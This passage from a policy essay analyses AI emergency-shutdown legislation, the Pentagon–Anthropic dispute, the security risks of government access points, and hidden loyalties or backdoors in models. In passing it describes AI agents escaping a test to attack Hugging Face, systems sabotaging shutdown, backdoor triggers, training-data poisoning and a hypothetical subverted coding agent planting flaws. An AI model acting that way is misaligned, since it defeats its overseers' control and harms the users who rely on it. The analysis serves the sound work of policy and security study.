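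- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would operate the switch itself and DHS would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. DHS would then check this through audits or inspections.

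A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. DHS would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for a week before the company got an answer. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for violations in general and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The higher fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15% of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion, so a large company might be able to afford to disobey. The government could also sue for a court order, which would probably be more effective against such a company.

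The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the June export-control order against Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but the bill's emergency power might not have applied to either one.

The June order was about weak safeguards, which aren't on the list of covered incidents. The Hugging Face attack might not be covered either, because it began in a test and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". DHS could argue that the agents had left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The company could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The duty to maintain a switch would apply whether or not these events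 counted as covered incidents.

Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). DHS could try to include them later, since it would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updated the definitions. That would not give developers a way to stop copies that people had already downloaded.

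### Later bills, California and Britain

The House bill, H.R. 9917, was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a switch but let the company decide whether to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which was enough to block it. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

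The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the House on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. On 24 September, Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a House bill that is also called the AI Emergency Button Act.

A different draft bill, by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune, may have a better chance of passing. Semafor describes it as the only viable option before 2027. Cruz has said it concerns catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. The senators had not published the text, so it was unclear whether it included a shutdown power.

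In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that told officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff and report by 16 November. The order did not itself require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

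The resulting report recommends more state power than the experts' brief might suggest. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes proposals for independently verified shutdown plans, state-ordered shutdowns and limits on using AI to build more advanced AI. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, although a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

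California's proposal would let officials act once they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, whereas the federal bill would make DHS wait for a covered incident. Acting earlier could prevent more harm, but officials would have to rely more on predictions, which may be wrong.

Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that the power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. An order to the developer would only help if the developer could contain the system but refused. Otherwise, the state would need help from a cloud company or data-centre owner, possibly in another state.

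The recommendations are not binding. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation he wanted passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December and can propose new bills then, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. A British switch would have limited reach, because the government could order companies to cut off users in Britain but couldn't easily stop a model running on servers in the United States.

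### The dispute over shutdown powers

The sponsors mainly argue that a government should settle its emergency procedure before an emergency. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, says the June order showed that the federal government had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He also compares the bill with existing safety measures. Subways and factories have emergency stops, and federal agencies can order contaminated food off the shelves or dangerous cars recalled.

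The comparison to a car recall works well for a hosted model, which the company can turn off centrally. It works less well for an agent that has escaped, because officials may not know where it is running. Unlike a car, an AI system may also resist, and the bill's list of incidents includes systems that sabotage a shutdown.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The order would come only after officials had identified an incident and consulted other departments, which supports his objection. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also makes a weaker objection, that the law could create a "false baseline of safety" in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. This is possible, but the bill doesn't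 stop a company from doing more, and Thierer offers no evidence that AI companies would do less because of it.

Thierer also worries about abuse. AI systems handle speech and information, so a government with the power to turn them off could use it to censor. An "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly because of similar fears. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the administration in office would decide when to use the new power. The bill limits this discretion by listing the incidents it covers, requiring proportionate action and providing for court review. But the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe many ordinary software errors, and a company would have to obey before a judge considered whether DHS had stretched the definition.

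Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exclude a small developer of such software, but if the software ran on a covered model, it would stop working if that model were shut down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's article that such a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. Moving customers to an earlier version of the model would reduce the disruption, unless that version had the same fault.

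Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill names an official and a set of incidents, so this criticism applies less to it than to shutdown powers in general. It is still unclear what would be shut off once a model has been delivered or copied. A shutdown switch would also be a target for intruders, who might use it to disable a service that hospitals depend on.

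### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government had two models taken offline without any of these laws. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. According to Lieu, the government had concluded that the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic disputed the evidence.

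Both models stayed offline for 18 days, until the government lifted the controls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says the order temporarily blocked access. Lieu's office says Commerce used an export law "to shut down those systems". The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it shut the models down for everyone because Anthropic had no way to tell Americans apart from other users.

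The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a hosted model if the developer cooperates. It also shows that a developer can carry out a narrow order only if it knows which accounts the order covers. This developer could suspend any account but didn't have that information. Identity checks like those used for access tiers could have helped, but only if they covered individual users.

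Nationality was also a poor proxy for the danger, since an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. Restricting the models' help with hacking for all users would have matched the government's concern more closely, and is one of the milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. But Anthropic would have needed reliable safeguards to enforce that restriction, and officials already believed its safeguards were too weak. If they were right, a temporary shutdown may have been the only immediate measure certain to work.

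Both models were on servers that Anthropic could control, neither had escaped, and the company obeyed the order. The order therefore didn't test the situation that the kill-switch bills mainly concern, and it provides little evidence about how officials would stop an agent whose location nobody knew.

### The Pentagon and the model it already had

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government feared that a company had too much control over a model. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "all lawful use" of their AI, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or weapons that fire without human involvement. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports the government's argument that the military couldn't rely on a company that might "pull the plug" because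 of its views on AI safety.

A supplier could interfere in three ways, which need different safeguards. It could alter a model it has already delivered, change the next version, or train refusals into a model before delivery.

Anthropic told the court in a filing that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see how the Pentagon used it and had no technical ability or kill switch to control it, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The claim is plausible for a copy on a closed network.

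A hidden backdoor would be an exception, although someone would still have to get the trigger to the model, perhaps in a document that an analyst asked it to summarise. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test a model before deployment, but tests may miss a backdoor. The Pentagon could rule out a remote connection much more confidently, by controlling the network.

The company does have the second power, because it designs every new version. Judge Gregory Katsas treated this as central at the hearing in May, saying the technology was changing so fast that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. The Pentagon could keep an old version it had tested, but it would fall behind anyone using newer models.

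The third power is refusal, which requires no connection after delivery. A model trained to refuse to help select targets would still refuse on a closed network. The Pentagon can test for this more easily than for jailbreaks, because it knows which tasks it wants done and no attacker is choosing the prompts. It could run thousands of its own tasks and count the refusals. If it had access to the weights, it could probably train the refusals away, as others have done with open-weight models, though its contract might forbid this.

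Katsas also raised a problem that doesn't depend on the supplier's intentions. Even without a kill switch, he said, "The model is unpredictable." A model might refuse a permitted task because its training generalised in a way nobody planned. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to test models and keep a backup, but it applies to every company's models, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic would be a greater risk than its competitors.

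The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based that distinction on trust. She cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an increasingly hostile posture in negotiations. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the government didn't trust the company, it could stop buying from it. He argued that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first, and that the designation could exclude the company from other business and damage its reputation. Swingle said that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

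Early in the litigation, a federal court in California paused the measures it was reviewing, but the D.C. Circuit, hearing a parallel case, declined to pause the designation. As a result, Anthropic could not take new Pentagon contracts but could keep working for other agencies.

The later rulings focused on different kinds of control. In the California case, Judge Lin found on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the Pentagon's copies. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear of interference, citing the company's control over the model's design.

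The two findings are technically compatible, because a company that cannot reach a delivered copy can still decide how the next one behaves. Judge Lin's finding counters the fear that Anthropic could switch off a model during an operation, while the D.C. Circuit's reasoning concerns what the company might build into a model beforehand.

It is harder to say whether control over design should count as a security risk. Every developer has it, so by itself it can't distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly, so customers could plan around them or choose another supplier. In the Pentagon's favour, a refusal during an operation does the same damage whether or not the supplier announced its policy, and customers can't plan around limits not yet set. Testing each version before installing it and keeping a second supplier would address much of this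 risk, but testing takes time and the second supplier may impose its own limits.

The dispute also exposes a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company to be able to stop its covered systems but doesn't specify whether this includes copies on a customer's machines. The bill makes no exception for military systems. If the requirement did cover customers' copies, Anthropic would have to build the remote control that it told the court it didn't have, and the Pentagon would have a stronger reason to fear that the company could turn off military systems.

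## Security risks of access points built for governments

If a law required Anthropic to build a mechanism for stopping the Pentagon's copies of Claude, an enemy who gained control of it could stop them too. Security researchers have made this objection since the 1990s against access points, mechanisms built to let an outside authority inspect, override or stop a system. Most of their evidence comes from telephones and encryption, and how much of it applies to AI depends on the kind of access a government wants.

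### Four kinds of government access

| What the government wants to do | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on someone else's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Needs no new weakness, because the developer can let testers in | Does not arise before release |
| Read users' conversations | Usually needs none, because the service already handles the text | Needs added software that reports what people type |
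| Use a less restricted version | Needs none, because the developer can change an account's settings | Needs none, because the government runs its own copy |
| Override a model that others run | Needs none, because the developer can already change or stop it | Needs a new mechanism in the model, its software or the chip |

Testing before release is already common. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models since 2024, and that many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. Testing a model by sending it prompts adds no weakness, but it may not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and only the auditing teams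 with the weights and training data found it. Giving an agency its own copy of the weights for testing creates another place from which they could be stolen. Testers could avoid this by working on the developer's computers.

If a company has designed its service so that it can't read users' conversations, it would have to build a new means of access before anyone could read them through the company. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the same problem in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and process data in protected hardware that the provider can't see into. The providers still know who their customers are and how much computing power they use, and Lu considers routine reporting of such facts probably lawful in the United States. To report the data's contents, a provider would have to build a way to decrypt it. Lu argues that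 forcing providers to do this would be compelled speech, and that searching the data could violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

Even a modest reporting rule can lead providers to inspect their customers' data. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who were training large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A provider can measure computing power from outside, but Lu points out that it may have to look at the customer's data to judge what a model will be able to do.

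A developer can supply a less restricted version of a model, such as the Pentagon's Claude Gov, without weakening the public one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025, the commercial version refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

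### The argument against access points

Fifteen computer scientists set out the security case in 2015, when police forces wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, warned that such access would make systems more complex, require companies to keep keys they would otherwise delete, and concentrate those keys where attackers would look for them. Applied to AI models, the argument runs as follows:

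1. An access point works for whoever controls it, because software can check a key but not the motives of the person using it.
2. Sooner or later, someone steals a key, bribes an employee or abuses a procedure.
3. When many people use the same model, one such failure can affect all of them.
4. A system with the access point is therefore riskier than the same system without it.

Someone can accept this conclusion about added risk and still want the access point, if stopping a dangerous model would prevent more harm than the access point is likely to cause.

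The number of people with access makes a large difference. Suppose that each office with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in, and that these chances are independent. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one intrusion is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\% \text{ for one office}, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% \text{ for five}$$

The 1% is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI. Earlier access points give some idea of what can go wrong.

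### Changing the lock on a backdoor

Juniper Networks makes equipment that encrypts traffic between a company's offices. In December 2015 it announced that unknown attackers had added code to the equipment's operating system. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found two weaknesses. The first let intruders log in as administrators. The second let anyone with the right secret decrypt traffic they had recorded. The attackers had created the second weakness by changing the parameter $Q$ in Dual_EC, a random-number generator with a suspected US government backdoor.

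A simplified version shows why one number was enough. The generator has two public numbers, $P$ and $Q$, and a secret state $s$. In each round it outputs $Q^s$ and replaces $s$ with $P^s$, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. With $P = 8$, $Q = 5$ and $s = 3$, the output is 10 and the next state is 6. An outsider who sees the 10 shouldn't be able to work out the 6. But suppose that whoever chose the numbers knows that $5^6$ leaves a remainder of 8, which is $P$. They can raise the output to the same power:

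$$10^6 \bmod 23 = 6$$

They now know the generator's state and can predict everything it will produce, including encryption keys. (The real generator uses points on a curve, and numbers far too large for anyone to find the secret power by trial.)

An intruder can take over this backdoor by replacing $Q$ with 2, knowing that $2^3 = 8$. From the same state, the output is now 8, and the intruder can compute the next state, 6, as $8^3 \bmod 23$. The previous owner's secret no longer works, because $8^6 \bmod 23$ is 13.

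Juniper had chosen its own value of $Q$ instead of the one in the official standard. *Juniper* (2015), a blog post written as the news broke, compares this to changing the locks. In 2012 the attackers replaced Juniper's $Q$ with a different value. *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), by Matthew Green, one of the researchers who analysed the equipment, stresses that the attackers only swapped parameters and made no major changes to the encryption code. Green adds that the equipment may already have been vulnerable to someone else.

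The Juniper case is strong evidence that attackers can take over an access mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism caused the intrusion, since attackers who could edit Juniper's code could have planted something else, and they also planted an ordinary login backdoor. But a changed number is much harder to notice than new code, and this one went undetected for about three years. No law had required Juniper to provide access, so the case provides little evidence about how well an official body would guard its keys.

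### Wiretaps that served intruders

From 2004 to 2005, unknown intruders used functions designed for lawful wiretapping to tap about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and several of his ministers. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in 2007. The network's switches, made by Ericsson, contained software that could copy a call to a second line. Vodafone had not bought the companion product for ordering and logging lawful wiretaps. The intruders installed hidden software that used the copying functions directly, so there was no log to check. Ericsson discovered the hidden software only after text messages began to fail.

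The wiretapping functions were dangerous before any authority had started to use them, and the intruders exploited them without stealing a key from the police. This supports the claim that such functions work for whoever controls them. The intruders were clearly skilled and might have managed without the built-in functions, but they would have had to write the call-copying software themselves.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions affected systems that US authorities were using. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires American telephone companies to be able to conduct court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people,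 mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Such information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching.

This is the best evidence that official procedures get compromised, because the companies were operating them under a legal duty. It doesn't show that the duty caused most of the damage. Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so intruders could have stolen those without any wiretap law. The joint statement did not say how much of the other damage depended on the wiretap systems.

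### A key system that users could avoid

The US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones in 1993 and, as Abelson and colleagues recount, eventually abandoned it. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of it. Every call carried a field of data that let the police recover the call's encryption key once they had both halves of the chip's key. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if this field passed a 16-bit check.

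In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could fake the field. A random value passes a 16-bit check once in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ tries on average, and his equipment took about 42 minutes to find one that passed. This was slow for a telephone call but practical for email. The user could then use the government's strong encryption with a field that was useless to the police.

The flaw that Blaze found in Clipper let people avoid government access. It did not let criminals use that access themselves, so it doesn't support the common claim that Clipper proves access systems leak. Few people bought the telephones, so we can't tell from the episode whether the two agencies would have kept their halves safe. The people an AI override is meant to control will also look for ways around it, and someone who runs a private copy of a model has more freedom to do so than the owner of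 a sealed chip.

### How far one failure would spread

A telephone company serves millions of people, but the Greek intruders could follow only about 100 phones. Intruders who compromised a model could do more with less effort, because the model would carry out the work for them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence subverts one widely used programming agent in 2028. In this scenario, the agent adds subtle flaws to software at American banks, technology companies and defence contractors. When its developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe.

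The scenario is invented, and it involves poisoned training data instead of an official access point. An override controlled by a single key could fail on the same scale, because whoever stole the key could use it on every copy that received their command. Giving each customer's copy a different key would limit the damage if one key were lost. But the authority would then need to store all the keys, and a thief who got into the store would have every key.

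### The case for a well-guarded access point

Supporters of access points can reply that nobody has to keep the whole key in one place. In the toy signature scheme used earlier for backdoors, the secret key was 43, and the signature on message 2 was $2^{43} \bmod 77 = 30$. Suppose that one agency holds the number 20 and another holds 23, which add up to 43. The first calculates $2^{20} \bmod 77 = 67$ and the second $2^{23} \bmod 77 = 74$. Multiplying the results gives the signature:

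$$67 \times 74 \bmod 77 = 30$$

The agencies have signed a command together without either seeing the other's part of the key. This resolves an old objection to split keys, that somebody had to assemble the whole key before using it and could lose it then.

With the hypothetical 1% risk of theft per year, each agency has an 18% chance of losing its share within 20 years, and there is about a 3% chance that both do. If the agencies replace their shares every year, a thief has to steal both in the same year, and the chance of that happening over 20 years is about 0.2%. These figures assume that the two thefts are independent. Someone could also defeat the system without theft by deceiving both agencies with a forged court order.

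Secure hardware can protect each share by keeping the key inside a device that signs commands but never reveals the key. An intruder therefore has to keep using the device, and loses that ability once the owner notices. Logs help the owner notice, but only if every use of the access point creates an entry and the people who can use the access point can't delete it. In the Greek case, the intruders bypassed the product that would have kept a log.

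Apple and Microsoft already guard keys of comparable power. They sign their software updates, and someone with the signing keys could send harmful code to a very large number of computers. The companies have mostly kept these keys safe for many years, which is good evidence that not every important key eventually leaks. But a company signs its own updates through one controlled process, while a wiretap system has to answer requests from many police forces, often urgently, so more people can make mistakes or be deceived. So a stop command that a government expected to issue once in ten years would be easier to protect than a system for reading conversations every day.

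The strongest reply to the security argument is that developers of hosted models can already stop them, change them and usually read what users type. A government order to use these powers adds no technical weakness, since an intruder who gained them could do as much damage without such an order. The export-control order of June 2026 took two models offline this way. The security argument applies fully when a government wants its own direct connection, which gives a second group of people access to the controls, or when it wants to reach copies that other people run.

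### The dilemma of a secret override

A government might prefer a secret override, because people who know about one can prepare for it. If other people can find the override, opponents can remove it from their copies of the model, and anyone who learns how to trigger it can use it. Customers cannot check that a model has no override if nobody else can detect one.

Outsiders who discover a government override could use it or remove it. Requiring a digital signature to trigger the override stops them from using it but does not stop them from removing it. The opponents a government most wants to control are the most likely to try this, and they could also publish what they found.

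Customers know that a model can contain a hidden override, and they may suspect a developer just because of the country where it is based. An honest developer has no way to prove that its model doesn't contain one. This is true even without a proof that such overrides are undetectable, because a clean scan can't rule out an expertly made backdoor.

During its dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, the Pentagon said in a March 2026 memorandum that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's records that explained how such a backdoor would work, or why the Pentagon's own testing would miss it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court held that the government's only remaining reason, its distrust of Anthropic, could not justify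 the penalties against the company.

The court's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't resolve the Pentagon's concern. Controlling the network rules out a remote connection but not a trigger in the weights, so the Pentagon still has to rely partly on trust, as do foreign buyers of American models and American buyers of Chinese ones.

Secrecy also tends to be temporary. The Greek wiretaps went undetected for months and Juniper's altered parameter for about three years. Once someone discovers a secret override in one copy, every customer has to assume that the other copies contain one too, even if they don't.

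### Declaring the override openly

One alternative to a secret access point would be a law requiring certain models to include a published stop mechanism, with a public key that lets anyone check who issued a command. Customers would know what they were buying, researchers could look for flaws, and courts could review each use.

Declaring the override removes the deception, but people can then find the override and remove it. A declared override therefore binds mainly those who have a reason to keep it. A hospital could lose its licence for deleting the override, and inspectors could check that its software still matched the approved version, but a criminal with a downloaded copy of the model would delete it. Wiretapping laws similarly bind telephone companies but not people who build their own encrypted radios, and governments still find those laws useful.

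Declaring one override also doesn't show there isn't a second. Customers might become more suspicious of a government that had openly asked for control. A published mechanism needs as much protection as a secret one, because intruders know it exists and what they would gain from its key.

Foreign customers may refuse a declared override. The appeals court's ruling in the Pentagon case suggests how a government might treat such an override. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the legal definition of a supply chain risk, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic had been open about these limits. The judges did not doubt its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they said the definition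 depends on what a supplier does, not its reasons.

Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain about what their systems will do. If that is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject a company's openly stated limits, it is an even better reason for a foreign army to reject a model that Washington could switch off. The ruling may not be final, since Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October 2026 and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

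### Hidden loyalties and the agencies that test for them

A government or company could also want a model that favours it all the time, rather than only on command. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish backdoors from two other ways of subverting a model, systematic bias and secret loyalty. Systematic bias, such as a consistent preference for the Chinese Communist Party's views, is the easiest of the three to detect because it appears whenever testers ask about the subject. A model with a secret loyalty needs no specific trigger because it looks for opportunities to help whoever it secretly serves, and it hides what it is doing. Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot do this well but may soon be able to.

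Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding hidden triggers. A backdoor might require two conditions at once, such as American-style code and the name of a particular agency. If each appears independently in one test prompt in 1,000, both appear in one in a million. Checking the training data may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which a language model failed to pick out poisoned examples, even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

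They report one case outside the laboratory, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek used in training in 2025, and the resulting model would drop its safeguards in response. The case suggests that the kind of outside poisoning Souly and colleagues tested can happen in practice. It is consistent with the finding that nobody has documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, if that means one built to spy on users or sabotage their work.

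The developer's own staff are the people most able to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. An outside check would therefore be valuable, and governments have a strong reason to provide one, because a model that quietly favoured its developer could affect many official decisions. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

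The Foundation for American Innovation argues that government testing of models for hidden loyalties creates its own danger. The US bodies that could do this testing, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or their own superiors. The executive branch also has power over developers because it grants export licences for chips, enforces competition law and signs large contracts, including Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025. The foundation concludes that a government with access to check a model can also use that access to shape the model's behaviour.

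Officials who can only test a model can't change its weights, so the developer would still have to retrain it. But testing makes it easier to pressure the developer, because officials can identify the answers they dislike and then test the next version to see whether those answers have changed. Officials also learn what their own tests would miss, which is useful to anyone who wants to hide a loyalty in the model. The developer might make changes without being asked, because a company that depends on an agency's approval learns to anticipate what the agency wants.

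Loesel considers compulsory approval the greatest danger. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering having security agencies review new models before release. Loesel expects that an administration with the power to delay a release could first ask for proof of safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagreed with federal policy. He points to China, where a registration scheme for algorithms became a licensing system with political conditions. He proposes keeping testing voluntary. This would reduce the government's leverage but not remove it, because it would still control contracts and export licences.

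Neither Loesel nor the foundation gives an example of a US official asking for a hidden loyalty. There is better evidence that officials will use their power over a developer to change a model's terms of use. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply the model without its restrictions. The district court later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Anthropic refused this demand, which became public, but a demand for a hidden loyalty would be secret, and a company that agreed to it would have no reason to tell a court.

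The foundation proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar independence. It would have a legal right to test the models that officials use and would publish its results where possible. Developers might welcome this, because a company pressed to plant a loyalty in its model could truthfully reply that the evaluator would probably discover it. To make that reply convincing, the evaluator would need the weights and training data, as the auditing experiment suggests, and some proof that the model it examined was the one in use. It would also have to keep everything it received secure. Because Congress has political interests too, the evaluator would need protection from congressional pressure as well.

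*A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to use several suppliers, which would limit the damage if testing missed a secret loyalty, and to obtain their testing tools from someone other than the company under test. If a ministry used three models from separate developers, a loyalty planted by one company's executive would affect only part of its work, and differences between the models' answers might reveal it. Using several suppliers would help less against poisoned text on the public web, which all three developers might have collected, or against a government that had pressured all three.
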